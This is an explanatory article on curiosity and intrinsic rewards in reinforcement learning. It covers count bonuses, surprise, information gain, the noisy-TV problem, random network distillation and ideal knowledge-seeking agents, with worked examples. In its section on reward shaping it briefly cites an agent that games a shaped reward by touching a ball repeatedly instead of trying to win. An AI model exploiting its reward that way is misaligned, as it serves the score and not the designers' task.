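# Curiosity and intrinsic motivation in AI agents, and their relation to truth-seeking

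## Curiosity, exploration and truth-seeking: the basic ideas

In artificial intelligence, curiosity usually means a way of scoring a learning program. Besides points for progress on a task, the program gets points for meeting something new, for observations it failed to predict, for improving its predictions, or for gaining influence over what happens next. Researchers also call this intrinsic motivation, a term from psychology. They wanted it mainly for tasks in which trial and error alone hardly ever succeeds. Some people have since also hoped that a curious program will come to hold true beliefs, and even that a sufficiently curious AI would have reason to keep humans alive. Assessing these ideas requires some vocabulary, mostly from reinforcement learning, with a little from probability.

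### An agent, a policy and a reward

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error from a numerical score. The program is called the agent, and whatever it acts on is called the environment. At each step the agent receives an observation and chooses an action, and the environment returns a new observation and a number called the reward. The policy is the rule the agent uses to choose its next action, based on what it has done and observed. Training adjusts the policy to raise the total reward the agent can expect over time.

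Murphy's book-length overview, *Reinforcement Learning* (2025), gives an example small enough to work out by hand. An agent starts in one of the three middle cells of a five-cell column and can move up or down. The run stops when it reaches either end. Entering the bottom cell earns a reward of 1, and every other move earns 0, so the best policy is to move down. The value of a move also depends on the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1 that the designers multiply a reward by for each step of delay. With a factor of 0.9, moving down is worth 1 from the cell next to the bottom, 0.9 from the cell above it and 0.81 from the one above that.

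The agent does not start out knowing these values and has to estimate them from experience. If the top cell in the example instead gave a reward of 0.2, and the agent's first few runs all ended there, its only estimate above zero would be for going up. A greedy policy, which always takes the action with the highest estimate, would then keep going up and never find the reward of 1 at the other end. To find it, the agent must sometimes take an action that looks worse. The choice between using what the agent already knows and trying something new is called the exploration-exploitation tradeoff. Exploration here means acting to get experience the agent has not had, whether or not the agent learns anything from it.

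The simplest remedy is to add randomness. Under the epsilon-greedy rule, the agent takes a random action a small fraction of the time and otherwise takes the action that looks best. Murphy reproduces a comparison with two actions and a random fraction of one in ten. The epsilon-greedy agent takes the better-looking action 95% of the time, whether the two estimates are 9 and 1 or 5.1 and 4.9. Boltzmann exploration takes the size of the gap into account, so the agent takes the better-looking action about 55% of the time when the estimates are 5.1 and 4.9, and practically 100% of the time when they are 9 and 1. Neither rule tracks where the agent has already been.

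### Rewards that almost never come

Random exploration works well enough when nearly every action earns some feedback. It fails when rewards are sparse, meaning the agent must carry out a long and specific sequence of actions before the score changes. The standard example in *An Information-Theoretic Perspective on Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning* (Aubret, Matignon and Hassas, 2023) is the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge*, in which the player collects keys and torches to get from room to room. The first reward is a key at the end of a precise path along ladders and ropes and over a skull. In the game's 99-room labyrinth, random play reaches that key about once in 500,000 attempts, according to an estimate cited in *Knowledge and surprise*, Nagel's (2023) lecture on the philosophy of curiosity.

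The odds of reaching a reward by random play fall quickly as the path to it gets longer. If each step offers two moves and only one of them continues the path, random play gets through 20 steps about once in a million tries, and through 100 steps about once in 10<sup>30</sup>. Until the agent gets its first reward, every policy it has tried has scored zero, so it can't use the score to tell better policies from worse ones.

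Designers can add hints to the reward by hand, a practice called reward shaping. Murphy gives the example of a football-playing agent that gets a small extra reward for touching the ball and may learn to touch it repeatedly instead of trying to win. Hints provably leave the best policy unchanged if they depend only on the change in some fixed rating of situations as the agent moves from one to the next. But someone still has to supply the rating. Aubret and colleagues point out that in a navigation task, a good local hint requires knowing the shortest path to the goal, which is the problem the agent was supposed to solve.

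An intrinsic reward avoids most of this labour, because it is a score computed from the agent's own experience or predictions, whatever the task. The score for progress on the task the designers set is the extrinsic reward. The usual way to combine them is a sum:

total reward = extrinsic reward + weight × intrinsic reward

(Aubret and colleagues put a weight on each term, but only the ratio affects which policy is best.) To see what the weight does in the column of cells, let the intrinsic reward be 1 the first time the agent enters a cell and 0 afterwards. Suppose the agent has visited every cell except the bottom one and now stands just above it. It has found the reward of 0.2 at the top, which is three moves away and so worth 0.162 after discounting. It has no evidence of a reward at the bottom. With a weight of 0.1, the unvisited cell is worth only 0.1 to the agent, so it turns back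 one step short of the goal. With a weight of 0.2, it enters the bottom cell and collects the extrinsic reward of 1 plus an intrinsic 0.2. After that, the first-visit rewards have run out, but the agent keeps going down because of the extrinsic reward.

So the weight matters a good deal, and the right value depended on the 0.2 at the top, which had nothing to do with novelty. In a world much larger than five cells, a high weight would cause the opposite problem, because the agent would keep collecting first visits and neglect the task. Designers can also set the extrinsic reward to zero, so that the agent has only curiosity to guide it. Methods differ in what the intrinsic term measures, and first visits are the easiest to compute.

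The simple sum of the two rewards looks doubtful as a model of living creatures. In their neuroscience review *Curiosity-driven exploration*, Modirshanechi, Kondrakiewicz and colleagues (2023) report evidence that brains process information and ordinary reward along partly separate pathways, and that people switch between pursuing the two faster than a single combined score would allow. They prefer a model with two policies, one trained on each kind of reward, which compete to determine the next action. But they describe the weighted sum as the traditional approach in machine learning.

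### Where the idea came from

In a leading psychological theory of the mid-twentieth century, Clark Hull traced all behaviour to bodily needs such as hunger, thirst and the avoidance of pain. Barto (2012), in *Intrinsic Motivation and Reinforcement Learning*, collects some of the animal findings that did not fit this theory: hungry rats explored unfamiliar spaces instead of eating, rats crossed electrified grids to reach new territory, and rhesus monkeys worked for hours at mechanical puzzles without any reward. Harry Harlow ran the puzzle experiments, and a paper he published in 1950 was apparently the first to use the term "intrinsic motivation".

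Daniel Berlyne, the psychologist who probably did the most to identify what excites curiosity, named novelty, surprise, incongruity and complexity, and thought that moderate amounts of these attract most. He also distinguished specific exploration, which aims at learning some particular thing, from diversive exploration, which relieves boredom. Research on machine curiosity has tended to lose this distinction, which *Five Properties of Specific Curiosity You Didn't Know Curious Machines Should Have* (Ady, Shariff and colleagues, 2022) traces to his 1960 work. Berlyne doubted that diversive exploration had much to do with curiosity.

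Loewenstein (1994), in *The psychology of curiosity*, built an influential theory of the specific kind. It describes curiosity as a feeling of deprivation that arises when someone notices a gap in their knowledge or understanding. The theory explains why curiosity can be intense yet pass quickly, and why the answer so often disappoints. It also requires that a person be able to frame the question before the lack of an answer can bother them. Ady and colleagues use the term "known unknown", and argue that the usual methods of machine curiosity would not produce the full range of behaviour that goes with one, such as stopping once the question is answered. The agent in the column of cells is a small example, since it gets a reward for visiting new cells but has no question about any of them.

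Computing had a few precedents, but the research that gave machine curiosity its present form starts with Jürgen Schmidhuber, then at the Technical University of Munich. *A possibility for implementing curiosity and boredom in model-building neural controllers* (Schmidhuber, 1991) proposed a program with two parts. A world model learns to predict the next observation, and a controller chooses actions and gets a reward whenever the prediction is wrong. As the model gets better at predicting a situation, the controller stops getting reward there and moves on, which Schmidhuber called boredom. The scheme's flaw is that the controller keeps collecting reward from any random part of the environment, because predictions about it never improve.

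A revised version, Schmidhuber's *Curious Model-Building Control Systems* (1991), followed within the year. It defined curiosity as "the desire to improve a predictor of the reactions of an environment" and based the reward on changes in how reliable the predictions were. Schmidhuber added this reward to any external reward, which is the weighted sum above with a weight of one. In a test world of 100 states, partly random and partly lawful, the world model's error on the lawful part fell up to ten times faster than under random search. Even this toy world included the hard part of the problem, which is distinguishing what the agent has not yet learned from what cannot be learned. Oudeyer and Kaplan (2007), in *What is Intrinsic Motivation?*, later classified the growing number of computational versions and related them to psychologists' accounts.

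The word "intrinsic" changed its meaning when it moved from psychology to computing. In psychology it describes why someone acts. Aubret and colleagues give the example of two students doing the same mathematics homework, one out of interest, and so intrinsically motivated, and the other for the grade. In computing it describes how a reward is calculated. An extrinsic reward is a fixed function of the environment, so picking up the same key in the same situation earns the same reward the tenth time as the first. An intrinsic reward depends on what the agent has already experienced. This definition does not involve enjoyment, and Barto notes that the standard theory of reinforcement learning does not refer to pleasant or unpleasant feelings. Engineers write the curiosity formula just as they write the task score, so an intrinsic reward does not come from the agent in the way that a person's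 interests are their own.

Barto goes further and doubts that intrinsic and extrinsic rewards can be clearly separated. Every reward signal in an animal, including the one for food, arises inside the body, so the signal's location can't distinguish the two. He proposes a continuum in which the more indirectly a rewarded activity serves survival and reproduction, the more readily people call the reward intrinsic. The distinction is easier to make in a program, because one can check whether the reward formula refers to the task.

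### What a coin toss teaches

Some intrinsic rewards depend on what the agent believes, so they need a measure of belief. Suppose a drawer holds two kinds of coin, one that lands heads three times in four and one that lands heads once in four. An agent draws a coin without knowing its kind and gives each kind a probability of 50%. These are its prior probabilities, the ones it holds before an observation. If the coin lands heads, which is three times as likely with the first kind, the agent now gives that kind 75% and the other 25%. These are its posterior probabilities. The general method, Bayes' rule, is to multiply each prior by the probability of the observation under that hypothesis, then rescale the results so that they add up to one. The posterior after one toss is the prior for the next. A second head would change the probabilities to 90% and 10%, while a tail would return them to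 50% each.

Entropy measures how spread out such probabilities are. It is the average amount of information still needed to settle which possibility is true. It equals minus the sum, over all possibilities, of each probability times its logarithm, and is measured in bits if the logarithms are to base 2. The agent starts with an entropy of 1 bit about the kind of coin. This falls to 0.81 bits when the probabilities are 75 to 25 and to 0.47 bits when they are 90 to 10, and it would be zero if the agent were certain. Entropy can also rise. If a tail follows the first head, it goes from 0.81 bits back up to 1, and the agent is less sure even though the evidence is good.

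The agent in this example is uncertain about both the kind of coin and the result of the next toss. After a thousand tosses it will almost certainly have identified the coin, so the entropy about the coin's kind will be close to zero. The next toss will still have an entropy of 0.81 bits, which no amount of study can reduce. Nagel makes the same point with Schmidhuber's example of a screen of white noise, which is full of information in the technical sense but contains no regularity that an agent could learn. The distinction matters because an agent that gets a high reward whenever its predictions fail may watch such a screen indefinitely, which researchers call the noisy-TV problem.

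Low entropy does not guarantee truth either. A tails-heavy coin will come up heads twice in a row one time in sixteen. When it does, the agent is 90% sure of the wrong answer, and its entropy has fallen as much as if it had been right. More tosses would very probably correct the mistake, if the agent keeps tossing. Philosophers mark the difference between belief and knowledge by using the word "knowledge" only for what is true. Nagel notes that a person can believe something false but cannot know it.

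### A researcher in a library

In everyday talk about curiosity, people don't distinguish between four activities that can occur separately. Suppose a local historian has said in print that a mill burned down in 1790, while a colleague dates the fire to 1810. An insurer's ledger somewhere in the county library would settle the question.

A person who goes to a library to learn about a mill is exploring if she opens books she has never opened before. She may open forty in an afternoon, on subjects such as beekeeping and canal law, and learn nothing about the mill. Similarly, an agent rewarded for visiting each state for the first time may score very well without answering any question.

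Knowledge-seeking is acting to reduce uncertainty about how the world works. The historian does this when she asks which document would show whether the fire was in 1790 or 1810, and then requests that ledger, which may be the only book she needs to open. In the drawer example, tossing the coin is knowledge-seeking at first. By the thousandth toss it mostly no longer is, although each result is still unpredictable.

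Suppose the ledger records a payment for the fire in 1810. Truth-seeking means inquiring and revising beliefs so that they come to match the facts, including unwelcome ones, so it requires her to give up her date. She could instead decide that the clerk made a slip and stay sure of 1790, or she might have avoided the ledger in the first place. According to *The demand for and avoidance of information*, an economics paper on what people choose to find out, people look for information on questions they like thinking about and avoid it on questions they don't. The paper also treats curiosity as a basic desire to fill gaps in knowledge, so someone can be very curious about mills and still avoid one particular ledger. The agent with the coin cannot have this problem because Bayes' rule fixes how it revises its beliefs, but the problem comes up for any learner whose beliefs change by a less exact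 process.

An agent can form true beliefs without curiosity. Nagel points to AlphaZero, a program that learned chess with a reward only for winning, and argues that such agents gain knowledge in the full sense: once training has converged on an optimal policy, their estimates of what each action is worth are stable because they are correct. The argument seems sound, but it covers only estimates of the value of actions, and only where training does converge on an optimal policy. The greedy agent in the column of cells also has a stable estimate, that going down is worth nothing, but this estimate is false and lasts because the agent never acts in a way that would test it. Nagel's case for curiosity is that it speeds up learning in a world where rewards are rare and an animal sees only part of its surroundings at a time.

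Honesty is saying what one believes. If the historian privately accepts 1810 but leaves 1790 in the second edition of her book because a correction would be embarrassing, she has sought and found the truth but is misleading her readers. A historian who never asked for the ledger and repeats 1790 in good faith is honest but wrong. An agent's reports are actions, and a reward for first visits or better predictions does not depend on whether the reports match its beliefs. Designers who want honest reports have to find a way to score the reports directly.

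## How a curiosity reward is calculated

A curious agent's behaviour depends mostly on what its intrinsic reward measures. Five kinds of formula recur in the research: the count bonus, surprise (also called prediction error), learning progress, information gain and empowerment. They can lead to completely different behaviour in the same place, even one as simple as a room with three devices.

Each device has two buttons. On the lamp, one button turns the light on and the other turns it off, and the agent already knows this. On the screen, either button shows the result of a new coin toss, and the agent knows that the coin is fair. The box always shows the same colour, whichever button the agent presses. The agent has not yet pressed either button on the box, and it gives red and blue a probability of 50% each.

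### The five formulas

A count bonus is an intrinsic reward that shrinks each time the agent sees the same thing again. A common version is

reward = β / √N(s, a)

Here s is the agent's current state, a is the action it takes, N(s, a) is the number of times it has taken that action in that state, and β is a constant that sets the size of the bonus. *Unifying Count-Based Exploration and Intrinsic Motivation* (Bellemare, Srinivasan and colleagues, 2016) explains the square root: the uncertainty of an estimate shrinks with the inverse square root of the number of observations, so the bonus falls at the same rate as the agent's uncertainty about the action. For simplicity, suppose β is 1 and N counts every press of a device, whichever button the agent uses. On each of the three devices, the first press then earns 1, the second 0.71 and the tenth 0.32.

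Surprise is how improbable an observation was under the agent's forecast:

reward = −log p(o′ | o, a)

Here o is the current observation, o′ is the next one, and p(o′ | o, a) is the probability that the agent's model assigned to o′ before the agent observed it. Base-2 logarithms give the reward in bits. An outcome that was assigned a probability of 100% gives a reward of 0 bits, and one that was assigned 50% gives 1 bit. The lamp therefore gives no reward, the screen gives 1 bit at every press, and the box gives 1 bit the first time and nothing afterwards.

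When an observation is a long list of numbers, such as the brightness of each pixel in an image, programs usually compute the squared prediction error instead, which is the sum of the squared differences between the predicted and actual numbers. *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* (Burda, Edwards and colleagues, 2018) treats this error as a form of surprise. If the forecast is a bell curve of fixed width centred on the prediction, −log p equals the squared error multiplied by one constant, plus another.

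Learning progress is the fall in prediction error as the agent learns:

reward = e<sub>n</sub>(A) − e<sub>n+1</sub>(A)

A is an event, e<sub>n</sub>(A) is the agent's error in predicting it after n observations, and e<sub>n+1</sub>(A) is its error on the same event after one more. If the error is measured as surprise in bits, the first press of the box reduces the agent's error on the box's colour from 1 bit to 0, which earns a reward of 1 bit. On the screen, the error is 1 bit before and after every press, so the agent makes no progress and gets no reward.

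Information gain is how far an observation moves the agent's beliefs about which world it is in:

reward = sum over all θ of p(θ | h, o′) × log [ p(θ | h, o′) / p(θ | h) ]

Each θ is one hypothesis about how the world works, and h is everything the agent has done and seen so far, including the action it has just taken. The prior p(θ | h) is the hypothesis's probability before the agent observes o′, and the posterior p(θ | h, o′) is its probability afterward. Statisticians call this sum the Kullback-Leibler divergence of the posterior from the prior. There are two hypotheses about the box, "always red" and "always blue". If the box shows red, the probability of "always red" goes from 50% to 100%, which contributes 1 × log(1 / 0.5) = 1 bit, and "always blue" contributes nothing because its posterior is zero. Pressing the screen earns 0 bits, because the agent already knows the coin is fair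 and no toss changes that belief.

Empowerment is how much an agent's actions can influence what it will observe. Caron, Hicks and Mavroudis (2025), in *On Efficient Bayesian Exploration in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, define it through the mutual information between the action and what follows, which is a difference of two entropies:

reward = H(o′ | o) − H(o′ | o, a)

The first term is the uncertainty about the next observation for someone who does not know the agent's next action, and the second is the uncertainty that remains once they know it. If the agent presses the lamp's buttons equally often, the first term is 1 bit and the second is 0, so the agent earns 1 bit per press. It earns nothing from the screen, where both terms are 1 bit, or from the box, where knowing the button never helps predict the observation. The reward depends on how often the agent presses each button.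 If it pressed "on" nine times in ten, it would earn only 0.47 bits per press from the lamp. Taking the highest value over all mixes of the two buttons removes this dependence, and for the lamp that value is 1 bit.

Learning progress and information gain agree in this room, but they are different quantities. In the example of the drawer with two kinds of coin, after one head the agent gives the heads-heavy kind a probability of 75%, so it expects tails with a probability of 37.5%. If the next toss is a tail, the surprise is 1.42 bits. The agent's beliefs then return to 50% for each kind, so another tail would have a probability of 50% and a surprise of 1 bit. Learning progress is the difference, 0.42 bits, while information gain is 0.21 bits. Most of the surprise came from the randomness of the toss and carried no information about the coin. Bellemare and colleagues prove that information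 gain can't exceed this kind of learning progress, provided that seeing an event never lowers the probability the agent's models give it.

Caron and colleagues define information gain differently, as the entropy of the prior minus the entropy of the posterior. This has the same average as the divergence, but the two can differ for a single observation. For that tail, the entropy version gives −0.19 bits while the divergence gives +0.21, so an agent rewarded by the entropy version loses reward whenever good evidence makes it less certain.

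### What each reward makes the agent do

Ten presses of one device earn these totals:

| Reward | Lamp | Screen | Box |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count bonus | 5.02 | 5.02 | 5.02 |
| Surprise | 0 bits | 10 bits | 1 bit |
| Learning progress | 0 bits | 0 bits | 1 bit |
| Information gain | 0 bits | 0 bits | 1 bit |
| Empowerment | 10 bits | 0 bits | 0 bits |

An agent with a count bonus presses whichever device it has pressed least. It will soon open the box, but only because the box is one of the three devices, and it will then keep cycling through all three. After ten presses of each device, another press still earns a bonus of 0.30.

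An agent that maximises surprise ends up at the screen and stays there. It may never learn the colour of the box, because the first press of the box and another coin toss both earn 1 bit. The reward gives the agent no reason to prefer the press, which would teach it something.

With information gain, the agent presses the box once, and it can work out beforehand that it should, because either colour would bring 1 bit. Learning progress measures learning that has already happened, so an agent relying on it has to try the box, or something like it, before it has any sign that the box is worth pressing. With either reward, the agent earns nothing more from the devices once it has seen the colour. Caron and colleagues think a good exploration bonus should fade to zero like this, because a bonus that persists can keep the trained policy away from the best solution to the designers' task.

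Empowerment keeps the agent at the lamp, switching it on and off at random. The agent learns nothing there and has no reason to open the box, so empowerment is an odd reward to call curiosity. It would make more sense in a room where the agent first had to find out which devices it could control.

### The noisy-TV problem

The screen is a small version of the noisy-TV problem, which arises even when the agent's model is perfect. Burda and colleagues point out that such a model still leaves an expected reward equal to the entropy of what happens next, so the agent will look for the events with the highest entropy. A screen that tossed eight coins at once would earn the agent 8 bits per press. A television showing static, with thousands of random pixels, would earn it more than almost anything else in a building.

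The obvious remedy is to reward only the errors that the agent could reduce by learning. Researchers call the uncertainty behind these errors epistemic, and the kind that no amount of data would remove aleatoric. Mavor-Parker, Young and colleagues (2021), in *Escaping Stochastic Traps with Aleatoric Mapping Agents*, use a standard formula that splits the expected squared error into three parts:

total error = noise + bias + variance

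Noise is how much the outcomes themselves vary. Bias is the gap between the true average outcome and the model's average prediction across all the experience it might have had. Variance is how much the prediction would change if the agent had seen different data. A curious agent should look for places where variance is high, but it observes only the total error. If heads count as 1 and tails as 0, the best prediction for the screen is 0.5, and the squared error is 0.25 on every toss. All of that error is noise, but the agent can't tell from a single error of 0.25 whether noise, bias or variance caused it.

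An agent can also get stuck on things that are not random. *Self-Supervised Exploration via Disagreement* (Pathak, Gandhi and Gupta, 2019) gives the example of a robot arm playing with a bunch of keys. The keys obey ordinary mechanics, but each key's position is so hard to predict that the error stays high. Burda and colleagues add that a weak learning algorithm, an overly simple model, or a part of the world that the agent can't see will have the same effect. So what counts as noise depends partly on the learner, and a better model could make some of it worth studying.

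The source of the noise also matters. *Beyond Noisy-TVs* (Hou, An and Du, 2025) distinguishes state noise, such as a television that is on regardless of what the agent does, from action noise, such as a television that changes to a random channel when the agent presses the remote control. Some methods cope with state noise but fail with action noise.

### Counting things that never come back

The formulas are easy to use in a room with three devices, but a robot's camera will hardly ever produce exactly the same image twice. Nearly every image therefore has a count of zero and gets the same count bonus. Information gain is also hard to calculate, because it requires a probability for every possible setting of the agent's model, and a neural network may have millions of adjustable numbers. Aubret and colleagues describe one attempt, called VIME, which uses a network with approximate probabilities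 for its settings, but they note that its developers showed its value only in simple environments. Most methods instead calculate something easier that behaves in roughly the same way.

Pseudo-counts, from Bellemare and colleagues, replace the count with a number inferred from a density model. This is a program that learns from the images the agent has seen and gives a probability to any image, including new ones. When an image x arrives, the method notes the probability the model gives it, written ρ. It then trains the model on x once and notes the new probability, ρ′. If the model were simply counting, and had seen x in N̂ out of n̂ images, the two probabilities would be

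ρ = N̂ / n̂  and  ρ′ = (N̂ + 1) / (n̂ + 1)

Two equations with two unknowns give the pseudo-count:

N̂ = ρ(1 − ρ′) / (ρ′ − ρ)

If the probability rises from 4% to 5%, the pseudo-count is 3.8, as if the agent had seen the image about four times in 95 observations. If it rises only from 4% to 4.1%, the pseudo-count is about 38, because the model had already learned such images well and one more example hardly changed it. The agent's bonus is β / √(N̂ + 0.01), where N̂ is the pseudo-count and the 0.01 prevents division by zero.

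Bellemare and colleagues tested the idea on the Atari game *Freeway*, where a chicken has to cross a busy road. Their agent waited at the bottom for 250,000 frames, moved up for the next 250,000, and then repeated both phases. The pseudo-count for reaching the top was almost zero at first and grew roughly in line with the real number of crossings. It also rose a little while the chicken was waiting, because the two scenes share much of the same image. The pseudo-counts were a fraction of the true counts, which by the end were 1,285 for the top of the screen and about 140,000 for the starting position. But they were in the right order, which is most of what the bonus depends on.

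How quickly a count-based bonus fades under noise depends on how many different states the noise can produce. With the coin-toss screen, the counts for heads and tails both rise, so the bonus fades, but it takes about twice as long. With static, Aubret and colleagues argue, each frame is a new state whose count never rises, so nothing drives the agent away. Mavor-Parker and colleagues, however, cite experiments in which count-based agents reliably avoided noisy televisions. Those experiments used simple grid worlds, where the noise could probably produce only a limited number of states. Some density models might also learn to treat all static as alike, which would make the pseudo-count grow.

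A pseudo-count also leaves out most of what an agent might need to learn about a room. The density model learns how often each kind of image appears, but not what the buttons do. Bellemare and colleagues prove that the information gain of a suitable density model is at most 1/N̂, but this information is about which images are common.

### Predicting only what the agent can affect

Another approach keeps the prediction error but changes what the agent has to predict. Pathak, Agrawal and colleagues (2017), in *Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction*, use the example of an agent watching leaves move in a breeze. No model will predict the position of every leaf, so a reward for errors in predicting pixels would keep the agent watching, although the leaves make no difference to anything it does. Their method, the Intrinsic Curiosity Module or ICM, has three parts that learn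 together:

1. An encoder turns each image s into a much shorter list of numbers, φ(s), called its features.
2. An inverse model takes the features of two successive images and predicts which action the agent took between them. Its errors also train the encoder, so the features come to contain whatever helps to identify the action.
3. A forward model takes the features of the current image, together with the action, and predicts the features of the next image.

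The intrinsic reward is the forward model's error:

reward = (η / 2) × ‖φ̂(s′) − φ(s′)‖²

The features of the next image are φ(s′), the forward model's prediction of them is φ̂(s′), and η is a constant. The squared double bars mean the sum of the squared differences. Leaves don't help to identify the agent's action, so training doesn't push the encoder to represent them, and failing to predict them doesn't add to the forward model's error.

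This works well against a television that the agent can't control, but it can fail when the agent holds the remote. In the room, if the agent can only choose between the screen's two buttons, the coin toss doesn't reveal which one it pressed, and the encoder can ignore the result. But if the agent can also do nothing, which leaves the picture unchanged, a new picture is good evidence that it pressed a button, so the encoder has to keep the picture in its features. The forward model can't predict the new picture, so the reward never fades. When Burda and colleagues put a television with a channel-changing action into a simulated maze, it drastically slowed learning for agents with this kind of curiosity, though some eventually reached the goal consistently.

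An encoder that ignores everything unrelated to the action can also discard facts that the agent could learn. The colour of the box is the same whichever button the agent presses, so with two buttons the encoder can drop it for the same reason it drops the coin toss. The agent then gets no reward for learning the colour, even though one press would reveal it. Aubret and colleagues describe a similar weakness with effects that appear only several steps after the action, because the inverse model compares two successive images.

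Burda and colleagues also tried an encoder that needs much less computation, a neural network with fixed random settings. Agents whose forward model predicted this network's output did surprisingly well in many games, perhaps because the target stays the same while the model learns. But random features aren't designed to filter anything out, and the television slowed these agents as well.

### Random network distillation

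The same research group then removed the prediction of the future altogether. In *Exploration by Random Network Distillation* (Burda, Edwards and colleagues, 2018), a network with random, fixed settings, called the target, turns each observation x into a list of numbers f(x). A second network, the predictor, sees the same observation and learns to produce the same list. The intrinsic reward is the predictor's error:

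reward = ‖f̂(x) − f(x)‖²

where f̂(x) is the predictor's output. The numbers in f(x) mean nothing. The method works because a neural network usually makes smaller errors on inputs that resemble the ones it has trained on, so a large error indicates an unfamiliar observation. To test this, Burda and colleagues trained a predictor on many images of a handwritten zero mixed with varying numbers of another digit. The more examples of the other digit the predictor had seen, the smaller its error on new examples of it.

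"Exploration by Random Network Distillation" acknowledges that the predictor could in principle copy the target so exactly that its error would be zero on every input, new or old, which would eliminate the novelty signal. In the paper's digit experiment, a predictor trained in the ordinary way did not generalise that far.

Burda and colleagues claim that the method avoids the noisy-TV problem because the target always gives the same output for the same observation, so the predictor has nothing random to predict. This is right for the coin-toss screen, which shows only two pictures. Once the predictor has matched the target on both, the reward disappears, even though the next toss is still unpredictable. With static, however, every frame is new to the predictor, so it can keep making errors even though the target's output for each frame is fixed. *Beyond Surprise* (2023) tested the method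 in a simulated maze with a noisy television and measured the intrinsic reward at several points of a run, finding that it was highest at the television.

Later theory supports using the error as a measure of uncertainty. *On the Equivalence of Random Network Distillation, Deep Ensembles, and Bayesian Inference* (2026) proves that, for infinitely wide networks, the predictor's squared error equals the variance among the outputs of many separately trained networks. Real networks have a finite width, so the result is an idealisation. Even in the ideal case, a low error shows only that the agent has seen similar things before, not whether it could predict their behaviour, because the predictor never receives an action or a next observation.

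### Disagreement among several models

Pathak and colleagues, in their 2019 paper, train several forward models instead of one, and the agent's reward is the extent to which the models disagree:

reward = average over i of ‖f<sub>i</sub>(o, a) − f̄(o, a)‖²

Each f<sub>i</sub>(o, a) is one model's prediction of the next observation, and f̄(o, a) is the average of these predictions. The models (five in the experiments) start from different random settings, and each trains on its own random sample of the agent's experience. Their predictions differ where the agent has little experience and converge once there is enough data.

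For the screen, with heads as 1 and tails as 0, five untrained models might predict 0.2, 0.4, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.9, which have a variance of 0.056. After many tosses all five predict about 0.5, the average result, and the variance is close to zero. A single model that predicts 0.5 would still have a squared error of 0.25 on each toss. For the box, the models disagree at first and then all learn to predict the same colour. So disagreement, like information gain, rewards the agent for the box but, in the long run, not for the screen. The agent can also calculate disagreement before acting, as it can with information gain, because the formula doesn't contain the next observation.

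The models can take a while to agree, however, because each sees a different sample of tosses and chance alone makes their estimates differ. If ten tosses have come out evenly, the variance between estimates based on samples of them is about 0.025, and after a hundred it is about 0.0025. These amounts are small for one coin, but a screen of static has thousands of pixels, and the reward adds up the differences over all of them. Such an agent can therefore watch a noisy television for some time before losing interest.

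The other drawback is that training several models takes more computation. In the experiments in *Variational Dynamic for Self-Supervised Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020), the ensemble used to measure disagreement had 26.47 million parameters, compared with 2.65 million for the forward model of the Intrinsic Curiosity Module.

### Measuring the noise or the progress

Two further methods try to separate noise from ignorance with only two predictions each. Mavor-Parker and colleagues have the agent predict the next observation and how much error noise is likely to cause in that prediction. The reward is the squared error minus the predicted noise, multiplied by a constant. For the screen, this would be 0.25 − 0.25 = 0 once the agent has learned how noisy the screen is. Until then, the agent still earns a reward for watching it. *Curiosity in Hindsight* (2022) separates noise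 from novelty with representations that the agent forms after seeing the outcome.

Learning progress was long recommended as a way to handle noise, but it was rarely practical to compute. In 2017, Pathak and colleagues wrote that they knew of no practical way to measure it. Hou and colleagues use one network to predict the next observation and a second to predict how large an error the first network's previous version would have made. The reward is this predicted error minus the current version's actual error, both on a logarithmic scale. On television static, the old and new versions do equally badly, so the reward is zero on average. Hou and colleagues prove that the reward is zero exactly when information gain is zero, but only under the assumption that observations are equally noisy everywhere. A noisy television in a quiet room breaks that assumption, so the case for the method rests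 on experiments.

In one of these, a simulated car explores a valley, and the score is the share of 100 combinations of position and speed that the car reaches. The noisy version uses action noise, which the agent triggers itself, as if with a remote control. It adds an action that freezes the car and replaces the observation with random numbers.

| Method | Coverage without noise | Coverage with noise |
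|---|---|---|
| Learning progress | 76.5% | 67.0% |
| Disagreement | 91.2% | 61.0% |
| Random network distillation | 45.5% | 28.0% |
| Error minus predicted noise | 33.0% | 13.2% |
| Prediction error in ICM-type features | 90.9% | 12.8% |

The collapse in the last row is expected, because the encoder has to keep whatever the agent's own actions change. It is much less certain that learning progress does better than disagreement. Hou and colleagues ran each method only five times, and with noise the results for learning progress varied by about 15 percentage points around the average. Without noise, their method covered clearly less ground than disagreement.

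## What an ideal knowledge-seeking agent would learn

When a real program explores badly, it can be hard to tell whether the fault is in its reward or its learning. Theorists can rule out weak learning by studying ideal agents, which have unlimited computing power, follow Bayes' rule exactly when revising their beliefs, and always choose the plan with the highest expected score. If an ideal agent stays ignorant of something it could have learned, the cause must be its goal or its prior.

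### Knowledge as the only goal

The best-known ideal agent is AIXI, which Marcus Hutter introduced in 2000. Its hypotheses about the world are computer programs that respond to actions with observations. Each extra bit of length halves a program's prior weight, so a 10-bit program has a weight of about one in a thousand and a 20-bit program about one in a million. AIXI takes this way of forming beliefs from Solomonoff induction, an ideal method of prediction. *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) notes that Solomonoff induction converges to correct beliefs on data from any computable source. But AIXI chooses its actions to gain reward, and it explores too little to overcome the bias of its prior. Like the greedy agent in the column of cells, it can settle on a poor policy and never discover that the policy is poor.

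Orseau, in *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents* (2011), kept AIXI's way of forming beliefs but dropped the reward. The resulting agent needs no one to supply rewards, because its only goal is to explore its whole world. Orseau proved that its behaviour becomes optimal in the long run for certain ways of weighting the future. In *Laurent Orseau on Artificial General Intelligence*, a 2013 interview with Muehlhauser, he added that such an agent faces no exploration-exploitation tradeoff, since exploring is its goal.

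The 2011 agent assumes a deterministic world, in which the same actions always produce the same observations. Each hypothesis then either reproduces everything the agent has seen so far or is wrong. The agent's score for a history h is

score = −W(h)

where W(h) is the total prior probability of the programs that still agree with h. The agent plans to make W as small as possible a fixed number of steps ahead. Suppose eight equally probable programs are left. One action would produce a 0 under four of them and a 1 under the other four, so it is certain to leave four. Another action would produce a 1 under only one program. It leaves seven programs with a probability of 7/8 and one program with a probability of 1/8, which is 6.25 on average. The agent therefore takes the action that splits the programs evenly.

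That is also the action whose result the agent is least able to predict. Its result has an entropy of 1 bit, against 0.54 bits for the other action. In a deterministic world, an agent can look for knowledge simply by looking for unpredictable observations, which is why researchers describe the 2011 agent as entropy-seeking. The shortcut fails once chance comes in, because the entropy of an observation then has two parts:

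entropy of the next observation = expected information gain + expected entropy due to chance

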